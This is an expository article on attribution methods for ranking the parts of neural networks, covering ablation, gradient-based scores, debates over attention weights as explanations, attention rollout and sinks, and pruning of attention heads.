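# Ranking the Parts of a Neural Network by Importance with Attention and Other Attribution Scores

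## What it means to rank the parts of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by one or more arrays of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. Each of these arrays is called a tensor. For example, the weights of a single convolution in an image classifier form one tensor.

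Ranking the parts of a network by importance means giving each part a number and sorting by that number. The parts, or components, may be single weights, tensors, neurons or whole layers. An attribution score is a number computed from the network's internals that represents how much an input or a component contributed to an output.

People rank the parts of a network mostly for practical reasons. An engineer fitting a network onto a small device wants to know which parts to delete. Another with a small amount of well-protected memory has to decide which weights to store there. A researcher who wants to understand or edit one behaviour of a language model needs to know where to start looking. Such rankings date back to at least 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* scored the units of small networks both to trim them and to understand what was left.

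### The components of a transformer

Large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and several components in each layer add their outputs to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any point, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components, and it does no processing of its own.

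Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it gives the current and earlier positions attention weights, which are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the linearly transformed vectors at those positions and adds the result to the stream. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights are good evidence of what a model used. A feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

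For a layer with H heads, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation in two steps:

x_mid = x + Attn₁ + Attn₂ + … + Attn_H

x_next = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

A last linear map turns the final vector into logits, one number for each possible next token. Because this map is linear, each logit is a sum with one term per component, if we ignore a rescaling step.

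The terms of that sum are not a reliable ranking, because each covers only the direct route from a component to the output, and the component's output is also part of the input to every later layer. A component with a tiny term can have a big effect through later layers, and a large term can be canceled by a later component. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this cancellation in some heads and neurons, which seemed to mostly erase what earlier ones wrote by adding its negative.

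### Removal, and two cheaper substitutes

The obvious remedy is to take the component out and see what happens. Let F be the output of interest, say the logit of the correct answer, and let hᵢ be the output of component i. Then

removal effect of i = F(h) − F(h with hᵢ = 0)

If F is an error instead of an output, the sign flips. Disabling a component like this is called ablation. The simplest replacement for the component's output is zero, but researchers also substitute its average output, or its output on some other input, which makes the test a form of activation patching. The choice matters because a zero may put later layers in a state that never arose in training. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly object that when removing an input lowers the prediction, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the missing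 input and how much from the disturbance of removing it.

The other problem is computing time. Removing components one at a time takes a full run through the test examples for each component, which is slow but often possible. Removing them in every combination is impossible. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, worked with VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 feature maps, each the output of one convolutional filter. These feature maps have 2⁴²²⁴ subsets, a number with 1,272 digits. Testing only the pairs would still take almost nine million runs.

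Hence the interest in estimates. The gradient ∂F/∂hᵢ is the rate at which F changes as hᵢ moves a little. Suppose that rate held steady all the way from the current value of hᵢ down to zero. Then

F(h with hᵢ = 0) ≈ F(h) − hᵢ × ∂F/∂hᵢ

and so the removal effect is approximately hᵢ × ∂F/∂hᵢ. This is gradient times activation, the first-order estimate of removal. One forward pass and one backward pass, the same computation that training uses, give it for every component at once.

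Each pass gives scores for a single input, so a ranking needs an average over a set of examples, called the calibration set. Molchanov and colleagues used the network's loss as F and averaged absolute values, because the signed products in a trained network tend to average to nearly zero.

Mozer and Smolensky had reached much the same formula by imagining a gate on each unit and taking the derivative of the error as the gate starts to close. They also found that it can rank units in the wrong order. They trained a network with two hidden units on a logic problem with sixteen cases, where one unit handled fifteen cases and the other handled a single exception. With the usual squared error, the fifteen-case unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit scored 0.033, so the less important unit ranked higher. With absolute error, the scores were 1.49 and 0.17. Squared error flattens as the output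 nears its target, so the gradient almost vanishes on the cases the network has learned best.

Flat regions are the standing weakness of gradients, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to get around them. The user picks a baseline x′ that represents absence, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input x. The score is the average gradient along the way, times the distance that the feature travelled:

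IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough. The scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Two features with the same role and the same values get the same score.

These formulas are closely related. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a removal effect is also a value times an average gradient. With a baseline of zero, the scores differ only in where the gradient is evaluated. Gradient times activation uses the gradient at the actual point. The removal effect averages the gradient along a path on which only part i shrinks to zero, and integrated gradients averages it along a path on which all parts shrink together.

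### From inputs to components

Integrated gradients scored inputs. The standard problem in explainable AI was to say which pixels or words had led to a prediction, and most of the well-known formulas come from there (Mozer and Smolensky's is an early exception). Carrying them inward takes little extra mathematics, because the output of any hidden layer is the input to the rest of the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, used the chain rule to split integrated gradients according to the hidden unit y through which the influence flows:

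Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

They named this quantity conductance. The conductances across any one hidden layer again add up to F(x) − F(x′). The borrowing later became so extensive that Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that attribution to inputs and attribution to components use nearly the same techniques and differ mainly in what they score.

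Absence is harder to define for a network's internal parts than for its inputs. A black image can reasonably represent "no input", but nobody has found an equally natural way to represent a missing attention head.

### A worked example

Take a function with two parts and a ceiling:

f(a, b) = min(a + b, 1), at a = b = 1

Removing a leaves the output at min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, and the same is true of b, so both removal effects are zero. The gradients are also zero, because a + b is 2, well above the ceiling of 1, and a small change to either part doesn't change the output. Gradient times activation is therefore zero too.

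Integrated gradients increases both parts together from 0 to 1, so that a = b = α. The sum is 2α, which reaches the ceiling at α = ½. The gradient with respect to a is 1 below that point and 0 above it, so its average over the path is 0.5. Since a changes by 1, its score is 0.5, and b gets the same score. The two scores add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, which is how much the output drops, from 1 to 0, when both parts are removed.

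| Measurement at a = b = 1 | a | b | both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 (sum) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 (sum) |

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network of this kind to show that removal and gradients both fail when a signal saturates. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to divide up the credit for the output, but all the numbers in the table are correct. Either part alone can be removed without loss, small changes have no effect, and half each is a reasonable division of the credit. The mistake is to use one of these numbers to answer a different question. For example, a user who deletes every component whose removal effect is zero would delete both parts of this network.

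A cleverer score would not help. To predict all the removals correctly, a would need a score of 0 and b a score of 0, while the two scores summed to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove the general version for the methods they compare: the scores match the effect of removing every possible subset only if the model behaves linearly. (At a = b = 0.3 the sum never touches the ceiling, and all three methods do agree, on 0.3 each.)

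Molchanov and colleagues found something similar in a real network, VGG-16. They measured the exact effect of removing each feature map on its own and found that removing some maps lowered the loss. Pruning those maps first preserved accuracy less well than first pruning the maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction. They usually removed one map, trained the network briefly, and scored all the remaining maps again before removing the next. In the toy example, re-scoring after removing a would raise the removal effect of b from 0 to 1.

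### Four meanings of "matters"

"This component matters" can mean that removing the component changes the output. The removal effect measures that change, and neither part in the example matters in this sense.

Importance can also mean that the component is enough by itself. Both parts of the example pass this test, since f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are both 1. To test this in a real network, researchers disable everything else, or they put the component's normal output into a deliberately corrupted run and check whether the network's normal behavior returns. A component may easily pass one of these two tests and fail the other.

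Importance can also mean sensitivity to small changes, which a bare gradient measures. Ancona and colleagues illustrate it with a model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. An extra dollar adds $10 to the total if invested in x₂, but only $1.05 if invested in x₁. But if the investor has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, the first has contributed $105,000 to the total and the second $10,000. The ranking by sensitivity is the reverse of the ranking by contribution, even in a model this simple.

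The fourth meaning is that the component is hard to replace or relearn. This is the one meaning the formulas don't measure, because they all treat the rest of the network's weights as fixed. Molchanov and colleagues pruned VGG-16 to about half its feature maps and a quarter of its computation, which lowered its accuracy (the share of images with the right label among the top five guesses) from 89.3% to 77.8%. Five more passes over the training data raised it to 84.5%, so the remaining parts could learn to make up more than half of the lost accuracy.

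When a researcher removes a component, later components sometimes change their output within the same run and partly compensate for it, without any training. Ferrando and colleagues describe this effect, called self-repair. It is one form of redundancy, which means that other components can do a component's work once it is gone. Redundancy makes the removal effect an awkward guide to what a component was doing beforehand, though the effect still accurately measures how much the network loses without it.

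### Measuring agreement

Because there are several importance scores, researchers need to measure how closely two of them agree. The Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same components and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The Jaccard index compares two sets by dividing the number of members they share by the number of distinct members in both sets combined, so two top-ten lists with five components in common score 5/15, or about 0.33. A score is faithful if it agrees with the effects of intervening on the model.

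By that standard, gradient times activation does fairly well. On a VGG-16 that Molchanov and colleagues had adapted to recognise bird species, its Spearman correlation with the absolute removal effect averaged 0.73 within layers, compared with 0.56 for the mean activation and 0.27 for the size of the weights. But a ranking that is sound within each layer can be close to useless for choosing between layers. Across all layers at once, the raw score's correlation was only 0.14, and it returned to 0.73 only after the researchers rescaled each layer's scores to a common size.

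Which score does best also depends on the test. Dhamdhere and colleagues took an image classifier and 100 images, and compared scores with removal effects for the ten top-scoring filters on each image. The Pearson correlation (computed on values, not ranks) was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for plain activation. The researchers warn that removing filters one by one favours gradient times activation almost by construction. In a second test, they used each score to pick a few filters and trained a new classifier on those filters alone to distinguish five kinds of image. Conductance did better here, with 69% accuracy against 57% for gradient times activation using five filters, and 82% against 76% using ten. The first test measures how much the network's output depends on each filter, while the second comes closer to measuring whether the chosen filters are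 sufficient for a task.

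## Attention weights as evidence of what a model used

Attention weights look like ready-made importance scores. Anyone can read them off a single forward pass without computing a gradient or removing anything. An attention head computes them from three vectors at each position j: a query qⱼ, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, all linear functions of the vector at that position. If the queries and keys have d numbers each, then for position i

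αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

The first line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The second line uses those weights to average the value vectors, and the matrix W_O maps the average back to the dimension of the residual stream.

People often infer from a high attention weight that the word at that position strongly influenced the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this habit to early visualisation studies, which found heads that linked verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") or pronouns to the nouns they stood for. The attention maps looked so much like grammar that readers took them as explanations. Attention weights score positions in a text, not parts of a network, but some methods use them to rank whole heads, for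 example by measuring how evenly each head spreads its attention.

### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. They tested both conditions on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and questions about short stories. Their main model was small. It consisted of a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, followed by one attention layer and a classifier.

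They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of words the two rankings put in the same order. Like Spearman's, it runs from −1 to 1. On film reviews, attention weights had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out effects, the effects of removing single words. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the average τ between attention and gradients was only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. Gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

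To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often tiny. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the highest original weight was on "waste" and the highest substitute weight was on "was", but the output was 0.01 (firmly negative) both times. One exception was discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words are enough to decide the label and changing the weights did change the prediction.

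In the same year, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance, whatever earlier layers had done to the words. They trained classifiers with five or ten classes on Yahoo questions and on IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews, then set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Removing the top-weighted item usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence for the claim. But in one set of models, which usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to, 84.2% to 89.6% of decisions stayed the same under either removal.

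Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight usually did better. In all 16 models with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before attention applies), the texts where the gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often needed a few fewer removals still. This product is gradient times activation again, with the attention weight as the activation.

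The encoder explains much of this. Once an LSTM has read the whole review, the vector at "waste" also contains information about the other words, and their vectors contain information about "waste", so the weight on a position doesn't reflect the use of that word alone. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handled each word separately, the τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts. Serrano and Smith needed far fewer removals to change the decisions of models without an encoder, and in those models attention did about as well as gradients or better.

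Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the second premise. They objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them, and had chosen new weights separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same number. They also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

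Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests on binary classifiers. In one, they fixed all the attention weights at equal values to see whether the task needed attention. Attention barely helped on news articles, where F1, an accuracy score that balances misses against false alarms, was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones. Datasets like this can't settle whether attention weights show what a model used. The gap was wider on the diabetes task, at 0.775 against 0.706. In another test, they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied a lot on the diabetes texts without a diagnosis, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

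The third test trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions on every text while keeping its attention as different as possible. This was harder than adjusting the weights text by text, but it worked. On film reviews, one adversary scored an F1 of 0.906, the same as the original to within half a point, with clearly different attention. (Other researchers have since trained models to show misleading attention on purpose.)

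The last test used one model's attention weights as fixed weights in a simpler network that processed each word separately. If the weights mark useful words, they should help the simpler network too.

| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
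| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights gave a better F1 than weights the simple network learned on its own, and on three of the four tasks the adversary's weights were much worse. So learned attention isn't arbitrary. But the test measures whether the highlighted words are useful for the task, and a word can be useful even if the original model didn't depend on it, just as neither part of the toy function min(a + b, 1) was needed.

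The two camps disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention mainly as a source of plausible accounts of how a model reached its prediction, and advised caution to anyone who wants the one faithful account. *Order in the Court*, a 2021 comparison of explanation methods, cites Bastings and Filippova, who later asked why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure importance already exist. All three 2019 papers based their conclusions on small, non-transformer models with one or two attention layers, mostly text classifiers.

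### What the weight leaves out

Even inside a single head, the formula shows a gap between weight and influence. Suppose a head gives two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. The contributions to the sum then have lengths

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The position with a tenth of the attention supplies more than five times as much as the other.

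Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the whole product. They fold the value map and the output map into one function, f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O, so that a head's output is Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). The score of position j is then the length of its term:

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

They applied this to BERT, an early transformer with 144 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives very high attention to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. The lengths of f(x) explain why, since the heads that attended to the separator most also tended to shrink its vector most. The Spearman correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separator tokens, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and almost zero (−0.06) for ordinary words. Common words generally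 had short vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues used translation to check the scores independently, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. They matched each English word with the German word that scored highest when the model took the English word as input. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with lengths, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, an established word-alignment program.

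The same experiment shows that ranking layers by average length can be misleading. The layer with the largest average length was also the best at aligning words the model had just read. But when German words were matched to the English word the model was about to produce, the layer with the largest average length had an error rate of 83.0%, compared with an average of 62.9% over all layers. The researchers did not explain the reversal.

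The norm-based score measures a contribution's length but not its direction. Two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, or point in a direction that has no effect on later layers. This helps explain why gradients did so well in Serrano and Smith's experiments. The gradient of an output with respect to αⱼ is the dot product of the vector at position j with the output's gradient, so it reflects both the vector's length and whether its direction matters to that output, while the attention weight reflects neither. The norm-based score also doesn't account for what happens to a contribution after the attention head that produced it, in the feed-forward blocks and later layers.

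### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, worked on the depth problem instead. In a high layer, each position already holds a mixture of many tokens, so a weight on position 3 says little about the third word. Their method, attention rollout, traces the mixture back to the input. It averages the attention weights over all heads in layer l to get a matrix W_l, then gives half the weight to the residual stream, represented by the identity matrix I:

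A_l = ½ W_l + ½ I

The rollout up to layer L is the product

R_L = A_L × A_(L−1) × … × A_1

Each entry of R_L is the sum over all paths from an input token to a position in layer L, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it. For example, suppose a model has two tokens and two identical layers. In each layer, token 1 gives itself a weight of 0.2 and token 2 a weight of 0.8, while token 2 gives token 1 a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix to account for the residual stream gives the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). After two layers, token 1's share from itself is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, and its share from token 2 is 0.52. This mixture is far more even than token 1's raw weights in the last layer, 0.2 and 0.8.

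Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then measured the effect of removing each input token by replacing it with an "unknown" token. In the first layer, raw attention correlated better with these effects than rollout did (0.69 against 0.32). In the last layer, rollout correlated better (0.71 against 0.29). A second method, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow through the pipes. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer (0.70), but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the second power for rollout.

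The gain largely disappeared on DistilBERT, a compressed, pretrained version of BERT fine-tuned to judge sentiment. In the last layer, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout may work better on tasks where one noun decides the answer than on sentiment, but gradients are also a weaker measure of importance than removal.

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, so the vector with length 0.1 in the example above would still get its weight of 0.9. It also gives the same scores whichever output the user wants to explain. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and had no benchmark that defined relevance independently of the model. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout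 to study how attention spreads influence, but treats it as an approximation and not as the way the model's hidden states (the vectors at each position in each layer) actually evolve.

### Attention sinks

Language models that generate text give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, much as BERT does to its separator. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks across this kind of model, including small ones, and traces them at least partly to the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1 even when no position holds useful information. Models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when they used a function that scores each position independently instead of softmax.

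A sink's attention weight is almost no guide to its content. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks appear even in strings of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, an open language model, attention to the first token and the length of that token's residual stream vector both jump at around the second layer. The longer vector doesn't mean that the token contributes more, because sinks have much shorter value vectors than other tokens, according to *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025). Some larger models also develop sinks in their middle layers, at uninformative tokens anywhere in the text, so dropping the first token from an analysis doesn't always remove every sink.

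Norm-based analysis handles sinks fairly well because a sink's short value vector offsets its large weight. Rollout lacks this correction. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would be biased towards the first tokens in models where tokens cannot attend to later ones, and a sink adds to that bias at each layer. Deleting a sink's position also does more than remove its content, because the softmax redistributes its large share among the remaining positions, which changes the head's entire output.

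### Moving attention in language models

The 2019 results came from classifiers and might not have held for language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a January 2026 paper on instructions not to say a given word, compared cases where a model obeyed with cases where it said the word anyway. Among the hardest cases, attention at the moment of decision didn't distinguish the two outcomes. The forbidden word in the instruction received 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it failed, and "Do not" received 0.6% both times.

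That is a correlation, and Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried an intervention. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks act as relays that carry context across a sentence. If attention to these function tokens is what matters, then more of it should help. They added a constant δ to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers:

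αᵢⱼ ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + δ) if j is a function token, and exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) if not

With δ = 2, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24%, but GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, though this result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the null results at 40 to 90 tokens could mean that the intervention didn't increase attention at those distances.

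By contrast, inserting a new comma at a clause boundary did less damage than inserting a random word at a random place. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the comma lowered the probability of the right word by 0.007, while the random word lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter for what the model computes at their positions, not for how much attention they later get. The comparison only partly supports this because it changes both the token and where it is inserted.

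Their other argument is weaker than they suggest. They measured how fast average attention fades with distance in each model, and how often the model could pick out the right name from four facts in its context. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention also fades less in OPT (by 82%, against 90% in Llama), so the model that keeps more attention also retrieves better, although they present the result as the opposite of what fading attention would predict. Three or four models of different sizes can't show much in either direction, and the intervention is better evidence.

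### Attention and correct answers in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and their attention maps can be laid over the picture as heatmaps. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found that how sharply focused the map was gave almost no indication of whether the answer was right. They tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Over 3,090 examples, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with how spread out the attention was and 0.001 with how many separate clusters it formed.

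Attention contained some information about whether an answer was correct. A classifier trained on the attention of all 32 layers of one model reached an AUROC of 0.725. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But a linear classifier, or probe, trained on the hidden state of a single layer did much better, reaching 0.956 for LLaVA and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL on questions about whether an object is in the picture. The same experiments, reported in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), gave only 0.738 for PaliGemma's probe. On two other sets of questions, PaliGemma's output confidence predicted correctness better than the probe did.

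Accuracy still depended on the image patches that received the most attention. Masking the top 30% of patches lowered it by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. These patches seem to help the model answer correctly, but concentrating attention on a region doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

A good probe also doesn't identify parts that are essential to the model. In LLaVA, ablating the five neurons that the probe relied on most lowered accuracy by 2 points overall and by 8.3 points on naming objects, while ablating five random neurons changed nothing. In PaliGemma, ablating the ten most predictive neurons lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and ablating 1,000 random neurons, about half the layer, lowered it by 1 point.

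## Choosing which attention heads to prune

Trained transformers often work almost as well after an engineer deletes some of their attention heads. This pruning saves memory and sometimes time. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, made BERT up to 17.5% faster by pruning half of its heads, although the gain almost disappeared when BERT processed only a few texts at once. There are about 10⁴² ways to choose half of BERT's 144 heads, too many to test, so researchers rank the heads by a score and prune the lowest-scoring ones first.

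### The gradient of a mask

Michel and colleagues gave each head h a mask variable ξ_h that multiplies its output:

attention output = Σ_h ξ_h Att_h(x)

Here Att_h(x) is what head h adds to the residual stream for text x. In the normal model every ξ_h is 1, and setting ξ_h to 0 removes head h. The importance score is the average size of the loss's gradient with respect to the mask:

I_h = E_x |∂L(x)/∂ξ_h| = E_x |Att_h(x) · ∂L(x)/∂Att_h(x)|

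L(x) is the loss on text x, and E_x is the average over the calibration set. The second form follows from the chain rule. It is gradient times activation again, applied to a whole head. Mozer and Smolensky used the same idea three decades earlier, with gates on single units.

The absolute value keeps opposite effects from cancelling, as in Molchanov and colleagues' score. Suppose that removing a head would raise the loss by 0.3 on half the texts and lower it by 0.3 on the other half. The signed gradients average to zero, as they do for a head that does nothing. With absolute values, the first head scores about 0.3 and the second still scores 0. I_h then estimates how much removing a head would change the loss on a typical text, in either direction. The drawback is that it no longer estimates the average effect of removal, which is about zero for both heads.

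Before using the score, Michel and colleagues directly measured the effect of removing heads from a model that translates English into French. They removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the English, one at a time. The full model had a BLEU score of 36.05, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points and the largest gain was 0.24. With 96 tests at a 1% significance threshold, about one of the eight is probably a false alarm.

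They also removed all but the best head from individual layers. This didn't significantly reduce BERT's accuracy at any layer, and it did little harm at most layers of the translation model. But in the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which connects the part that produces the French to the English input, it lowered the translation score by more than 13 BLEU points.

These tests changed one layer at a time. To prune across the whole network, Michel and colleagues divided each layer's scores by their overall size, as Molchanov and colleagues had recommended. They then removed the heads with the lowest I_h first, 10% of the total at each step, without retraining. The translation model lost about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance dropped noticeably, and further pruning made it fall steeply. On three other language tasks, BERT could lose 50% to 60% of its heads.

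Pruning heads in order of their individual removal effects gave worse results than pruning by I_h. This seems surprising at first, because those effects are measured by actually removing each head, while I_h is only an approximation.

Redundancy is the most likely explanation. Removing one head at a time measures how much the model loses while all the other heads can still compensate, but pruning soon removes some of those heads too. I_h is also computed on the intact model, but it can distinguish a redundant head from a useless one where accuracy or BLEU can't. For example, suppose a classifier is right whenever the sum s of its heads' contributions is positive, and it has the usual loss log(1 + e^(−s)). Heads A and B each contribute 2, and head C contributes 0.

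| Head | Contribution | Accuracy lost if removed alone | I_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.036 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.036 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing any one of the three heads leaves accuracy unchanged, so individual removal ranks them equally, and an engineer who deletes both A and B is left with a model that guesses at random. I_h ranks C first for pruning because the loss still has a slight slope where accuracy is flat. This advantage is fragile, since the gradients would also be zero with a hard ceiling such as min(a + b, 1). Noise probably hurt the removal ranking too. If 88 of 96 effects are too small to distinguish from chance, the order of those 88 heads is largely arbitrary.

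Redundancy among heads seems to develop during training. In the first two epochs (passes over the data) of a smaller translation model, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads pruned, regardless of their importance scores. From the tenth epoch on, Michel and colleagues could prune up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original BLEU score.

### Confidence, relevance and learned gates

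Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) worked on the same problem at the same time in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, using translation models with 48 encoder heads. They compared three ways to judge a head, including confidence and relevance. Confidence, the simplest, is the head's largest attention weight at each position, averaged over positions and texts, leaving out attention to the end-of-sentence token. To calculate relevance, they passed the output score backwards through the network and divided it among the parts at each step.

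Confidence and relevance mostly agreed. Many of the heads that ranked high on both attended to the previous or next word, and every such head had a confidence above 0.8. The clear exception was in the first layer, where each model had one head that was far more relevant than its neighbours. This head attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, its largest weight fell on the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon word. In the model where Voita and colleagues compared the two scores, the head's confidence was low, so pruning by confidence would have removed it early.

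Their third method learns which heads to keep. It multiplies each head by a gate g_h, much like the mask above, and adds a penalty for open gates to the training loss:

total loss = translation loss + λ Σ_h P(g_h ≠ 0)

During training the gates are random, and the model learns the probability that each one is open. This makes the penalty differentiable. Nearly all the gates end up fully open or fully closed, and a larger λ closes more of them. The encoder's other weights continue to train, while the decoder stays fixed so that it can't compensate for the missing heads.

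Voita and colleagues pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads on a standard English-Russian dataset and lost only 0.15 BLEU, and on the subtitles they pruned 44 of 48 and lost 0.25. Heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object, were generally the last to be pruned. When they put gates on all 144 heads in the model, including the decoder's, they could remove 69 (48%) with no loss, compared with about 20% for Michel and colleagues. The models and data differ, but retraining is probably the main reason for the gap.

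Retraining the network during pruning also changes what the ranking means. As the number of heads fell, some of the heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. A gate that stays open therefore marks a head that is useful in the retrained network, though that head may have done little in the original. Heads that can be removed from a trained model may also still help it to learn. When Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with as few heads in each layer as the pruned models had, the new models scored up to half a BLEU point lower.

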